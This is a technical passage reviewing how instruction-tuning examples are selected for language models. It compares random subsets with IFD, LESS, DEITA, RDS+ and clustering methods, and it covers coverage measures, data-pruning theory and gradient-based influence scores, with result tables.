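Xia and colleagues, at Jilin University and Alibaba, tested selection on two much larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million mostly machine-generated examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used each method to select 10,000 examples from each pool, and fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B, on every selection. They also drew five random subsets of the same size from each pool. They left out grading by an outside judge model because it would have cost too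 much at this scale.

Besides IFD and cross-entropy, they tested four other methods. SelectIT uses models to rate each example and favours those with high ratings given confidently and consistently. LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a target sample. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least like those already chosen. ZIP builds a set with little repetition, measured by how far a compression program can shrink it. In a later experiment, they grouped similar examples into clusters and took the longest from each.

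The scores below are averages of six measures: reasoning, school maths, programming, general knowledge, and strict and lenient scores on one instruction-following test, so instruction following makes up a third of the average.

| Training examples | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest of five | 57.04 | 51.64 | 58.52 | 52.79 |
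| Random, mean | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| Random, highest of five | 59.26 | 54.01 | 59.55 | 54.35 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Longest in each cluster | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
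| Whole pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

For Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, the five random subsets scored 57.04, 59.26, 58.29, 57.83 and 58.12. Their mean is 58.11, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the mean, is 0.80. The highest and lowest scores differ by 2.22 points. ZIP beat the first subset by 1.72 points but lost to the second by half a point, so a researcher who tested only one random subset could have reported either result.

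The six methods scored between 54.02 and 59.58 in that setting, and only DiverseEvol beat all five random draws. One such win is expected by chance, because a method no better or worse than random choice is like a sixth draw and has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest. Across six methods and four settings, chance would put about 4 of the 24 results above all the random draws and about 4 below them. The actual counts were 5 above, 4 of them from DiverseEvol and ZIP, and 10 below. Selection by these scores therefore hurt more often than it helped, perhaps because ranking, unlike random sampling, does not keep the pool's mix of tasks.

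Scores on individual skills sometimes changed much more than the averages. On OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B scored 55.04 in school maths after cross-entropy selection, while every random subset gave at least 81.65. Without the maths test, the cross-entropy model would have been slightly ahead of the random average. IFD selection gave Qwen2-7B a higher programming score than any random subset did (68.48 against at most 64.33) but lowered its general knowledge score from about 68 to 56.70.

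Selecting by length worked better, at least for one of the models. On OpenHermes, Llama3-8B scored 56.23 when trained on the longest examples in each cluster, while no random draw exceeded 54.01. On WildChat it scored 55.51 with the same method, which beat every random draw and training on the whole pool. Qwen2-7B had no comparable gain, and on WildChat it scored below the random average. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. But the method also spread its selections evenly over clusters, and its subsets matched the random ones in number of examples but not in tokens, so the extra training text could account for some of Llama3's gain.

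Xia and colleagues support their conclusion with a significance test that is much weaker than it looks. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. No method was significantly better than random choice, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.92. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the method has no advantage, and 0.05 is the usual threshold.)

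The test can miss real gains because it pools scores from very different benchmarks. The published p-values fit a calculation that ranks a method's six scores and their average against the 35 corresponding numbers from the random draws. For Qwen2-7B, scores are around 37 for strict instruction following and around 82 for school maths. A two-point gain in maths barely changes the ranking, because maths scores already outrank almost all the others. If a method narrowly beat the best of the five random draws on every measure in the OpenHermes setting, this test would give it a p-value of about 0.24. Yet if the five benchmarks were independent, a method with no advantage would beat all five draws on every benchmark only about once in 7,776 attempts.

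The test was unlikely to detect a real gain, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against a gain. The averages in the table are better evidence, but five random draws are too few to judge any single method firmly. A method no better than random selection would still beat all five draws one time in six, and reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 draws. Xia and colleagues also report only one run per method.

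Xia and colleagues also had to alter some methods to run them on such large pools. LESS normally needs a sample of the developer's target task, but they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead. DiverseEvol would have needed more than a terabyte of memory, so they simplified its selection step, and they acknowledge that this may have hurt its performance. The methods' original designers had reported clear gains on pools of roughly 10,000 to 300,000 examples. Xia and colleagues attribute the loss of those gains to scale, but the pools also differ in quality. Alpaca contains many wrong and irrelevant answers, so filtering them out can help more there than in a cleaner pool.

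### Rankings that change with the setup

Diddee and Ippolito used small pools to compare the AlpaGasus grade, IFD, response length and DEITA, a method that scores examples for quality and skips any that are too similar to those already chosen. Their four pools were Alpaca, Dolly, Evol (machine-written instructions that a model had made more complex) and FLAN (older language tasks in instruction form). They trained the original LLaMA-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples and used four kinds of evaluation, which gave over 60 configurations.

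The AlpacaEval results are win rates, corrected for length, from a judge model that compares two answers. DEITA beat random choice in every configuration, though its lead shrank when the number of selected examples grew from 5,000 to 10,000. The other methods won in some configurations and lost in others. On Dolly, IFD was the best method at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who chose a method by testing at 5,000 would have picked the worst method for 10,000.

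Chance explains some of these reversals. Dolly has only about 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least 5,000. With that much overlap, small chance differences can decide which subset ranks higher. The judge also compared answers to only 300 prompts, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of nearly 6 points in either direction.

The choice of test mattered just as much. Random subsets did worst on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they were competitive when Diddee and Ippolito averaged over a wider set of benchmarks, especially at larger budgets. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, with IFEval checking whether an answer obeys explicit requirements that a program can verify. Yet at 1,000 examples, a method's IFEval score was at best weakly related to its AlpacaEval win rate, and at 10,000 the relation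 was close to negative. On a fourth test, in which the model must recognise the answer that follows an instruction faithfully, training on the whole pool beat every subset.

Training settings added more variation. Diddee and Ippolito trained on 1,000 examples from each pool with three combinations of learning rate and schedule. Changing the combination moved a single method's MMLU score by up to 0.8 points. With the settings fixed, the best and worst pairings of method and pool differed by only 1.1 points.

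One of their results does favour selection. The "strict random" subsets, which exclude the examples chosen by four methods, did worse than everything else in most tests, so the scores must pick up something useful. But this exclusion removes most of the longest, most varied and highest-graded examples, leaving a poorer pool than the one a developer would sample from.

The price of selection was often higher than the price of avoiding it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated these costs in US dollars, using rented hardware and the prices of the time:

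| Pool | Judge's grade | IFD | DEITA | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 3.70 | 32.07 | 9.98 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 12.66 | 111.15 | 33.80 | 15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | 21.46 | 188.20 | 57.20 | 28.60 |
| Evol (196,000) | 50.00 | 427.00 | 130.00 | 216.00 |

Selecting examples at random or by length costs almost nothing. Scoring Alpaca by IFD cost about seven times as much as training on all of it. Keeping fewer examples doesn't reduce the scoring cost, because the program must still score the whole pool. Chen and colleagues presented lower cost as a benefit of their filter, which cut the training time of their smaller model from 80 minutes to 14. A random subset of 9,229 examples would have cut it by about as much, without the cost of grading. These costs are trivial at this scale but grow with the pool. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on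 eight high-end processors for one DiverseEvol selection, and they abandoned another method that would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 of them.

These studies all measured ability, and none measured refusals, attack success or misalignment. Some of the data was also poorly suited to studying those outcomes. Li and colleagues removed examples of what they called "AI censure" from the WizardLM pool before scoring it, and WildChat contains only user messages classed as non-toxic.

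Work from 2026 still uses random choice as a standard control. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which selects from a pool of two million examples, calls it "a strong and essential baseline". *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reran random choice, IFD, SelectIT, ZIP and several other methods with newer models, selecting 10,000 examples from each of three pools. In relative terms, its own method beat the best of the others by about 2 to 3 per cent on a Llama 3 model and typically by 1 to 2 per cent on a Qwen2.5 model. A 2 per cent gain on an average score of 55 is 1.1 points, and the standard deviation between random draws in Xia and colleagues' experiments was 0.5 to 0.9 points. Because the paper tests its own method, it isn't an independent replication. Its largest gains over training on the whole pool, 4.89 points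 for Llama 3 and 3.29 for Qwen2.5, came from the noisier data, which has more bad examples for a score to remove.

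## Why random subsets are hard to beat

A random subset roughly keeps the proportions of its pool, even if nobody knows what they are. If a fifth of the examples are programming questions, about a fifth of a random subset will be too. Ranking may not keep these proportions, because the top of a ranking can consist almost entirely of one kind of example. IFD, for instance, filled the top of its Alpaca ranking with requests for stories and lists. Pandia and colleagues think this is why difficulty scores do so poorly against random choice in fine-tuning, and they found a way to measure it.

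### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how closely a subset's mix of example types matches its pool's. Pools rarely come with labels for every type, so Pandia and colleagues used the model to find groups. Before fine-tuning, they ran each example through the model and recorded the model's internal state at the last token, a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar examples tend to have similar embeddings, so they used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the embeddings into *k* clusters.

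Let *P*(*j*) be the share of the pool that falls in cluster *j*, and *Q*(*j*) the share of the subset. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of them with their midpoint, *M*(*j*) = (*P*(*j*) + *Q*(*j*)) / 2:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*j*) ln(*P*(*j*) / *M*(*j*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*j*) ln(*Q*(*j*) / *M*(*j*)).

It is zero when the shares are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Here is an invented case with three clusters:

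| Cluster | Pool share | Subset share | Midpoint | Pool term | Subset term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.255 | −0.110 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.055 | −0.045 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | −0.162 | 0.309 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.155 |

Averaging the last two sums gives about 0.15 nats. With three clusters, a random subset of 100 examples would diverge from the pool by about 0.0025 nats on average, some sixty times less. The result depends on the number of clusters, *k*, so Pandia and colleagues averaged over many values of *k*, from 2 up to the number of examples in the subset, and over ten random seeds.

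### Does coverage explain the results?

Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense and reading. They compared random selection with selection by five difficulty scores. Random subsets had the lowest average divergence for every model, question set and subset size. Lower divergence was also associated with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 across the six pairs of model and question set (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

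Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each one mixes subsets of all sizes, and a larger subset both resembles the pool more closely and usually trains a better model. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if coverage had no effect of its own. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

A better test is to build subsets for coverage, by making as many clusters as there are examples to select and taking one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random choice, which fits the explanation that a random subset of a fairly uniform pool already covers it. Taking the hardest example from each cluster instead did not help, and when few examples were selected, it sometimes made the model worse.

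They then tried a mixed pool of 50,000 examples sampled from Tülu 3, an open collection of instruction data on many subjects. The table shows some of the scores for OLMo 2 7B.

| Test and budget | Random | One per cluster | Highest perplexity | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge, 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge, 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
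| Hard reasoning, 1% | 47.4 | 48.6 | 11.5 | 48.5 |
| Hard reasoning, 5% | 48.8 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Hard reasoning, 25% | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Programming, 1% | 30.8 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 45.9 |
| Programming, 5% | 36.5 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 45.9 |
| Programming, 25% | 37.5 | 40.2 | 31.4 | 45.9 |

With only 500 examples, the model trained on the highest-perplexity subset collapsed on reasoning and programming, while the model trained on a random subset scored within about a point of the one trained on the whole pool on reasoning. Taking one example per cluster beat random selection on general knowledge at every subset size. It also did better on reasoning at 1 per cent, but on programming it did worse at 1 and 5 per cent and better only from 10 per cent. The programming scores are noisy, however. Random selection scored 36.5 at 5 per cent, 31.1 at 10 per cent and 36.4 at 15 per cent, so a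 gap of a few points on that test could be luck.

Picking one example per cluster gives unusual material a larger share than it would get in a random subset, because a cluster of three odd requests contributes as many examples as a cluster of three hundred near-identical ones. The gains on Tülu 3 may therefore come from evening out the pool rather than from matching its proportions. Xia and colleagues' results also suggest that variety helps, since the two methods that most often beat all their random draws, DiverseEvol and ZIP, both select for variety.

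All of these results are for task accuracy, not alignment. Clustering examples by embedding similarity may also put a harmful request in the same group as a harmless one on the same subject.

*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) proposed the coverage explanation for image classifiers before it was applied to language models. Methods that keep the most "important" examples did worse than random choice once they discarded 90 per cent of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, a method that considered both coverage and importance scored 7.04 points above random choice and at least 19.56 above the earlier methods, so the best of those methods was about 12.5 points worse than random choice.

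A random subset also matches the pool's average quality, which leaves some room for improvement. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui et al., 2026) selected 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples with a method that breaks each embedding into learned features. The method adds one example at a time, favouring good examples with features that the subset still lacks. The random subset was already varied, scoring 156 on a measure of how widely the embeddings spread, against 158 for the new method and between 149 and 154 for three others. But its examples averaged 3.85 on an automatic quality score, against 4.99 for the new method, which used that score to select its examples.

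The new method beat random choice at all three model sizes, averaging 46.3 against 43.3, 58.2 against 55.5, and 61.6 against 57.3. This is some of the best evidence that selection can win on a large, mixed pool, but the comparison with random choice rests on single runs. The largest model scored 66.7 on general knowledge when trained on the random subset and about 78 when trained on any other subset, so an unlucky run probably widened the gap. The method also set quotas by length, and the subsets had the same number of examples but not necessarily the same number of tokens. Without the quality score, the largest model still averaged 60.5, so variety and the length quotas account for most of its lead.

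### Kinds of example too rare to sample

Random choice is at its weakest when something important is scarce. The calculation for LIMA's missing dialogues works for any kind of example: if it makes up a share *p* of the pool, a random subset of *m* examples contains none of it with a probability of about (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For a subset of 1,000:

| Share of the pool | Expected number | Chance of none | Chance of fewer than five |
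|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 3% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | over 99% |

A random subset needs about 3/*p* examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up a fraction *p* of the pool. For the rarest kind in the table, that is 3,000 examples. Even then, one example may be too few to teach the model anything.

Mixed pools can contain many rare kinds of example. If fifty kinds each make up 0.1 per cent of the pool, they account for only a twentieth of it together, but a random subset of 1,000 examples will miss about 18 of them. Clustering can recover those that form their own clusters.

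How much this matters depends on how the model is used. If test questions have the same mix as the pool, missing a kind of example that makes up 0.1 per cent of the pool can lower the average score by at most a tenth of a point, which barely shows in benchmark results. But a rare safety case can matter far out of proportion to its share of the pool.

### The theory of data pruning

Researchers who study image classifiers have developed a theory of data pruning, which means discarding training examples. The theory relies on models simple enough to solve exactly, which are very different from language models, but it helps explain when selecting examples by rank should beat selecting them at random.

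Training moves a model's weights according to the average gradient of its examples, so a subset with nearly the same average gradient as the pool should produce a similar model. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, use this idea to bound the difference between training on a subset and training on everything. They treat training as gradient descent with added random noise. For a random subset of *m* examples from a pool of *n*, the expected squared distance between the two average gradients is

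*V* (*n* − *m*) / (*m* (*n* − 1)),

where *V* is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the pool's average. With 500 examples from a pool of 50,000, this is about 0.2 per cent of *V*. Taking the square root, the subset's gradient is off by only 4 to 5 per cent of a typical example's deviation. Nobody has to identify categories or score anything to get this result. It does mean that a random subset imitates training on the whole pool, with whatever faults the pool has.

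In image classification experiments, Inane and colleagues swapped examples in subsets to bring the gradients closer. The swaps raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the initial subset had been chosen for high error. With a random initial subset, they reduced the estimated mismatch but left accuracy unchanged.

The same paper proves that a good subset can exist without any method being able to find it. In the proof, the data has about as many rare groups as training examples, and only some of those groups matter at test time. Someone who knew which groups mattered could train on a small subset and get almost no errors. Without that knowledge, a selection method's error doesn't vanish unless it has a validation set far larger than the training set. This is a worst case, and the theorem's lower bound on the error is at most about 0.002 per cent with its stated constants. The result is therefore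 little help in estimating how much ordinary methods lose.

#### Easy or hard examples

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyse a perceptron, a classifier that separates its inputs with a single flat boundary. The inputs are random, and a "teacher" perceptron supplies the labels, so every label is correct. The number of examples and the number of weights both grow without limit, at a fixed ratio. An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary and easy if it lies far away.

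The best choice depends on the size of the pool relative to the model. When the pool is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, and the developer should keep the easy ones, which show roughly where the boundary lies. In a large pool the easy examples are redundant, and keeping the hard ones is much better than random choice. With random examples, error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the score used to rank examples by difficulty is perfect, and the developer prunes more harshly as the pool grows, error can fall exponentially.

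Real scores are imperfect, and in the theory this limits how much pruning can help. If the score comes from a model whose boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 per cent of the pool brings no further gain, even with unlimited data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent. Fine-tuning studies often keep 1 to 10 per cent, so a score would have to be extremely accurate to justify that much pruning in this setting.

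The analysis does not include pretraining. Extending it suggests that a strong pretrained model should gain more from hard examples, because it already has the basics that easy ones teach. In one result that fits this, Sorscher and colleagues found that an image model pretrained on a large dataset did as well after fine-tuning on a selected 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. They also found that every difficulty score they tested on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, made the imbalance between classes worse, so even where selecting by difficulty worked, it needed partial class balancing to correct the coverage.

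For language models, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same switch. Removing hard examples helped when data was scarce, and removing easy ones helped when it was plentiful. The method in *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026) favours easier examples when it can keep many and examples of middling difficulty when it can keep few. At small budgets, it draws at random from a middle band about twice the size of the budget, to preserve coverage. With 10 per cent of the training data, the method beat training on the full set by 0.9 points on school maths and 4.8 points on harder competition problems.

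#### Why a ranking can fail however large the pool

Sorscher and colleagues assume correct labels, so hard examples are always informative. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, allow the same input to have different labels. They assume unlimited data, a fixed score for each example, and training that finds the best possible fit to the examples it receives. Under these conditions, a ranking keeps only the examples on one side of a score cutoff, and a bigger pool only adds more examples from that side. A random subset keeps the pool's distribution, so a model trained on it approaches the best achievable error as the pool grows.

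For example, a pool might contain 1,000 nearly identical questions, 900 correctly labelled "yes" and 100 mistakenly labelled "no". Selecting the 10 per cent with the most surprising answers would keep exactly the 100 mistakes, and the model would learn to answer "no". The same would happen with a pool a hundred times larger. In a simulation by Ayed and Hayou, keeping the 20 per cent of examples with the largest gradients made the model swap the two labels.

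For two-label problems and sufficiently flexible models, any score that takes the label into account provably does worse than random choice when the fraction of examples kept is small enough. The proof doesn't specify that fraction, but in earlier benchmarks most scores did worse than random choice when they kept 30 per cent or less.

Ayed and Hayou remove the bias by drawing part of the subset at random from the rejected examples and giving those examples extra weight in training. If a developer keeps 20 per cent of the pool, nine-tenths of it chosen by score and one-tenth at random from the rest, each random example needs 41 times the weight of a scored one, and the random tenth carries 82 per cent of the total weight. They don't claim that this method reliably beats plain random choice.

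Selection should harm a strong pretrained model less than the theorem implies. The theorem assumes a perfect fit to the kept examples, whereas fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that has already learned something about the rejected ones. But this protection is limited, since the reasoning score still dropped to 11.5 after training on the highest-perplexity Tülu 3 examples.

#### When a small subset beats the whole pool

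*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) allows for a flawed source of labels. It again studies a simple linear classifier with random, high-dimensional inputs, but the source's boundary can differ from the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries, the share of wrong labels is arccos(ρ)/π, so a source with ρ = 0.9 gets about 14 per cent wrong.

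A small, hard subset beat the whole pool only when examples were plentiful and labels were accurate. In the other three combinations, where examples were few, labels were inaccurate, or both, keeping everything was better than keeping a hard subset of any size compared. The theory favours easy examples when the labels are poor but the selector is very good, and the developer has plenty of data but must discard a fixed share of it.

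Dohmatob and colleagues apply this to mathematical reasoning. It predicts that a strong pretrained model needs only a few hard examples for problems within its reach, but many more for problems beyond it. They cite a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7 per cent on a 2024 competition exam after training on 1,000 examples curated from a pool of 59,000, and 53.3 per cent after training on the whole pool. On the hardest questions, though, scores rose from 28.4 per cent with 1,000 examples to 64.9 per cent with a million.

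The pattern is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. The small set's advantage is one question on a 30-question exam, and the comparison has no random subset of 1,000 examples. The theory also fits the case loosely. Its key quantity is the accuracy of whatever supplies the training labels. Dohmatob and colleagues equate this with the skill of the model being fine-tuned, but a different, stronger model wrote the solutions.

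Pruning can help in another way when some labels are wrong. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which a fifth of the labels were flipped at random. One model was trained on all the examples, and a second was trained only on those the first had classified correctly. The second model was more accurate. This selection rule is the opposite of keeping the hardest examples. The result is consistent with recent selection methods showing larger gains over whole-pool training when the instruction data is noisy.

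*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), another perceptron analysis, separates two possible benefits of curation. Curation may produce a better model than the uncurated data ever could, or it may only reach the same performance sooner. In the second case, a random subset should catch up as the budget grows. This could explain why DEITA's lead over random selection in Diddee and Ippolito's tests shrank between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. Distinguishing the two benefits requires tests at several budgets.

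## Choosing examples by their estimated influence on behaviour

A random subset usually represents its pool well, but developers may want a model that is better at arithmetic or gives fewer harmful answers than one trained on the whole pool. Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* distinguishes selecting a subset that represents the full dataset from selecting the examples most relevant to a target. Scores for quality, difficulty and length don't depend on the target, whereas an influence score estimates how much training on one example would change a chosen behaviour.

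### From one training step to an influence score

A model has weights θ, and the loss ℓ(*z*, θ) measures how badly it predicts the response in example *z*. The gradient ∇ℓ(*z*) lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Let φ(θ) be any number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the average loss on a few target answers. A step of size η on example *z* changes it by approximately

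φ(after) − φ(before) ≈ −η ∇φ · ∇ℓ(*z*).

The dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If φ is the loss on the target answers, the step lowers φ when the dot product is positive, meaning that the example and the target push the weights in broadly the same direction.

That covers a single step, but the developer cares about the finished model. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had counted slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights at which the average loss over the whole training set is lowest, so that the gradient of the average loss is zero. If example *z* now gets a small extra weight ε, the lowest point shifts by some small amount δ, and the gradients must cancel again at the new point:

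*H* δ + ε ∇ℓ(*z*) ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −ε *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*z*).

*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the behaviour and dividing by ε gives the influence score:

influence of *z* on φ = −∇φ<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*z*).

Read from right to left, the formula takes the push from one example, uses the inverse Hessian to convert it into a shift in the weights, and measures how much that shift changes the behaviour. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along one weight as along another, the same push moves the first weight only a tenth as far, because moving it would quickly worsen the fit to the other examples.

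Language models don't meet these conditions exactly. Fine-tuning usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. Some researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with much smaller tables for each layer. Others leave the Hessian out and compare gradients directly.

### Dot product or cosine

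There are two common ways to compare gradients. The dot product depends on both direction and length, while cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths and so depends on direction alone. The two can rank examples differently. In an invented model with two weights and a target gradient of (1, 0):

| Example's gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
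| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product ranks (3, 4) above (1, 0) because its component in the target's direction is three times as large. Cosine similarity reverses the ranking because (3, 4) has an even larger component perpendicular to the target.

The choice matters because of response length. A response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *LESS* that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. Selecting by dot product therefore favours very short examples. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on 5 per cent of a pool, with the average length of the chosen examples in brackets.

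| Target task | Random | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| Questions in many languages | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| Hard reasoning | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting examples by dot product did worse than random selection on two of the three tasks, while selecting them by cosine did better than random selection on all three. The cosine subsets also contained less text than the random ones, so extra tokens can't explain their advantage.

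### How LESS selects examples

LESS is the best-known method of this kind, and it has four steps.

The method begins with a warm-up, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four passes and saves a copy after each. To save computation, the training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a set of added ones, less than 2 per cent of the model's size. Most of the improvement over random choice depended on the warm-up. When Xia and colleagues took gradients from the base model instead, the average score over the three tasks was 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random choice. With the warm-up it was 49.3.

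Next, the program computes a gradient for every example in the pool at each saved copy. It adjusts the gradients for Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's step using a running record of earlier gradients. It multiplies each adjusted gradient by a table of random +1s and −1s, which compresses more than 100 million numbers into 8,192 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. For a pool of about 270,000 examples, this took 48 hours on one high-end processor, but the developer can reuse the results for any number of targets.

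The developer then supplies a few examples of the target task. For the test in many languages, nine were enough, one for each language. The score of a candidate *z* for a target example *t* is

Σ η<sub>i</sub> cos(∇ℓ(*t*, θ<sub>i</sub>), Γ(*z*, θ<sub>i</sub>)),

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th saved copy, η<sub>i</sub> the average learning rate during that pass, and Γ the Adam-adjusted gradient. If the target has several parts, such as different languages, the program averages the target gradients within each part and gives the candidate its best score on any part.

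Finally, the developer trains a model on the top-ranked 5 per cent of examples. This model can differ from the one used to compute the gradients.

LESS seems to match examples on more than shared vocabulary. For a target question in Bengali about a passage, a word-matching method and one based on the model's internal states both ranked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, highest. LESS chose an English example in which the model had to answer a question from a passage.

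Xia and colleagues also tested two stronger models, with three runs for each method and a fresh random subset each time:

| Model and target task | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, general knowledge | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, many languages | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, hard reasoning | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
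| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, many languages | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B, hard reasoning | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in every comparison, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, though the smallest gain is within the variation between runs. It also often beat training on the whole pool. On general knowledge, fine-tuning improved neither model, and selection only made the decline smaller.

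Another test, TruthfulQA, comes closer to measuring behaviour by checking whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model scored 48.0 after training on examples selected by LESS, 41.0 after training on random ones and 44.0 after training on the whole pool. LESS targeted ten questions from the same benchmark when selecting examples, so even this goal was fairly narrow.

### Targeted selection from millions of examples

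LESS requires a lot of computation when the pool is large. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, an open instruction dataset. They didn't have enough compute to run LESS on the whole pool, but they tested it on a sample of 200,000. Their method, RDS+, compares the model's internal states instead of its gradients. It averages the states over all the tokens of an example, giving later tokens more weight, and selects the candidates closest to the target examples.

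Each method chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The scores are averages over the tasks. "Balanced" random choice takes equal numbers of examples from each source where possible.

| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Text similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
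| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The scores that ignore the target did worse than random choice, and worse still with the larger pool. RDS+ improved with the larger pool, presumably because a larger pool contains more examples close to any given target.

Most of LESS's advantage here comes from AlpacaEval, the only test graded by a judge model, where LESS scored 37.9 and plain random choice 18.4. Over the other six tests, LESS averages 45.3 and random choice 44.6. RDS+ on the full pool has a larger lead over random choice on the same six, 50.0 against 45.0, although much of that lead comes from school maths. The random scores are means of three runs, while each selection method was run only once.

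Xia and colleagues had also tested selecting examples by the model's internal states, and it did worse than random selection on all three of their tasks. But they used only the state at the last token and aggregated scores differently. Conclusions about selecting by similarity can therefore depend on details that are easy to overlook.

Ivison and colleagues also compared a human-designed mixture with a random one, which is unusual at this scale. The makers of Tülu 2 had decided how much of each source to include. Their mixture of 326,000 examples averaged 49.5, against 47.5 for a balanced random subset of the same size and 50.9 for RDS+ with all seven tasks as targets. For the newer Tülu 3 the result was different:

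| Choice of 939,000 examples | AlpacaEval | Many languages | Reading | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.6 | 71.1 | 89.7 | 74.6 |
| Balanced random | 72.4 | 68.8 | 87.4 | 74.7 |
| Official Tülu 3 mixture | 71.9 | 67.4 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, aimed at the seven tasks | 80.2 | 72.1 | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, aimed at Arena Hard | 84.5 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

Here both kinds of random subset did slightly better than the official mixture. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the official mixture, because mixtures like it devote some of their examples to safety, which none of the seven tests measures.

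#### The 2026 comparison

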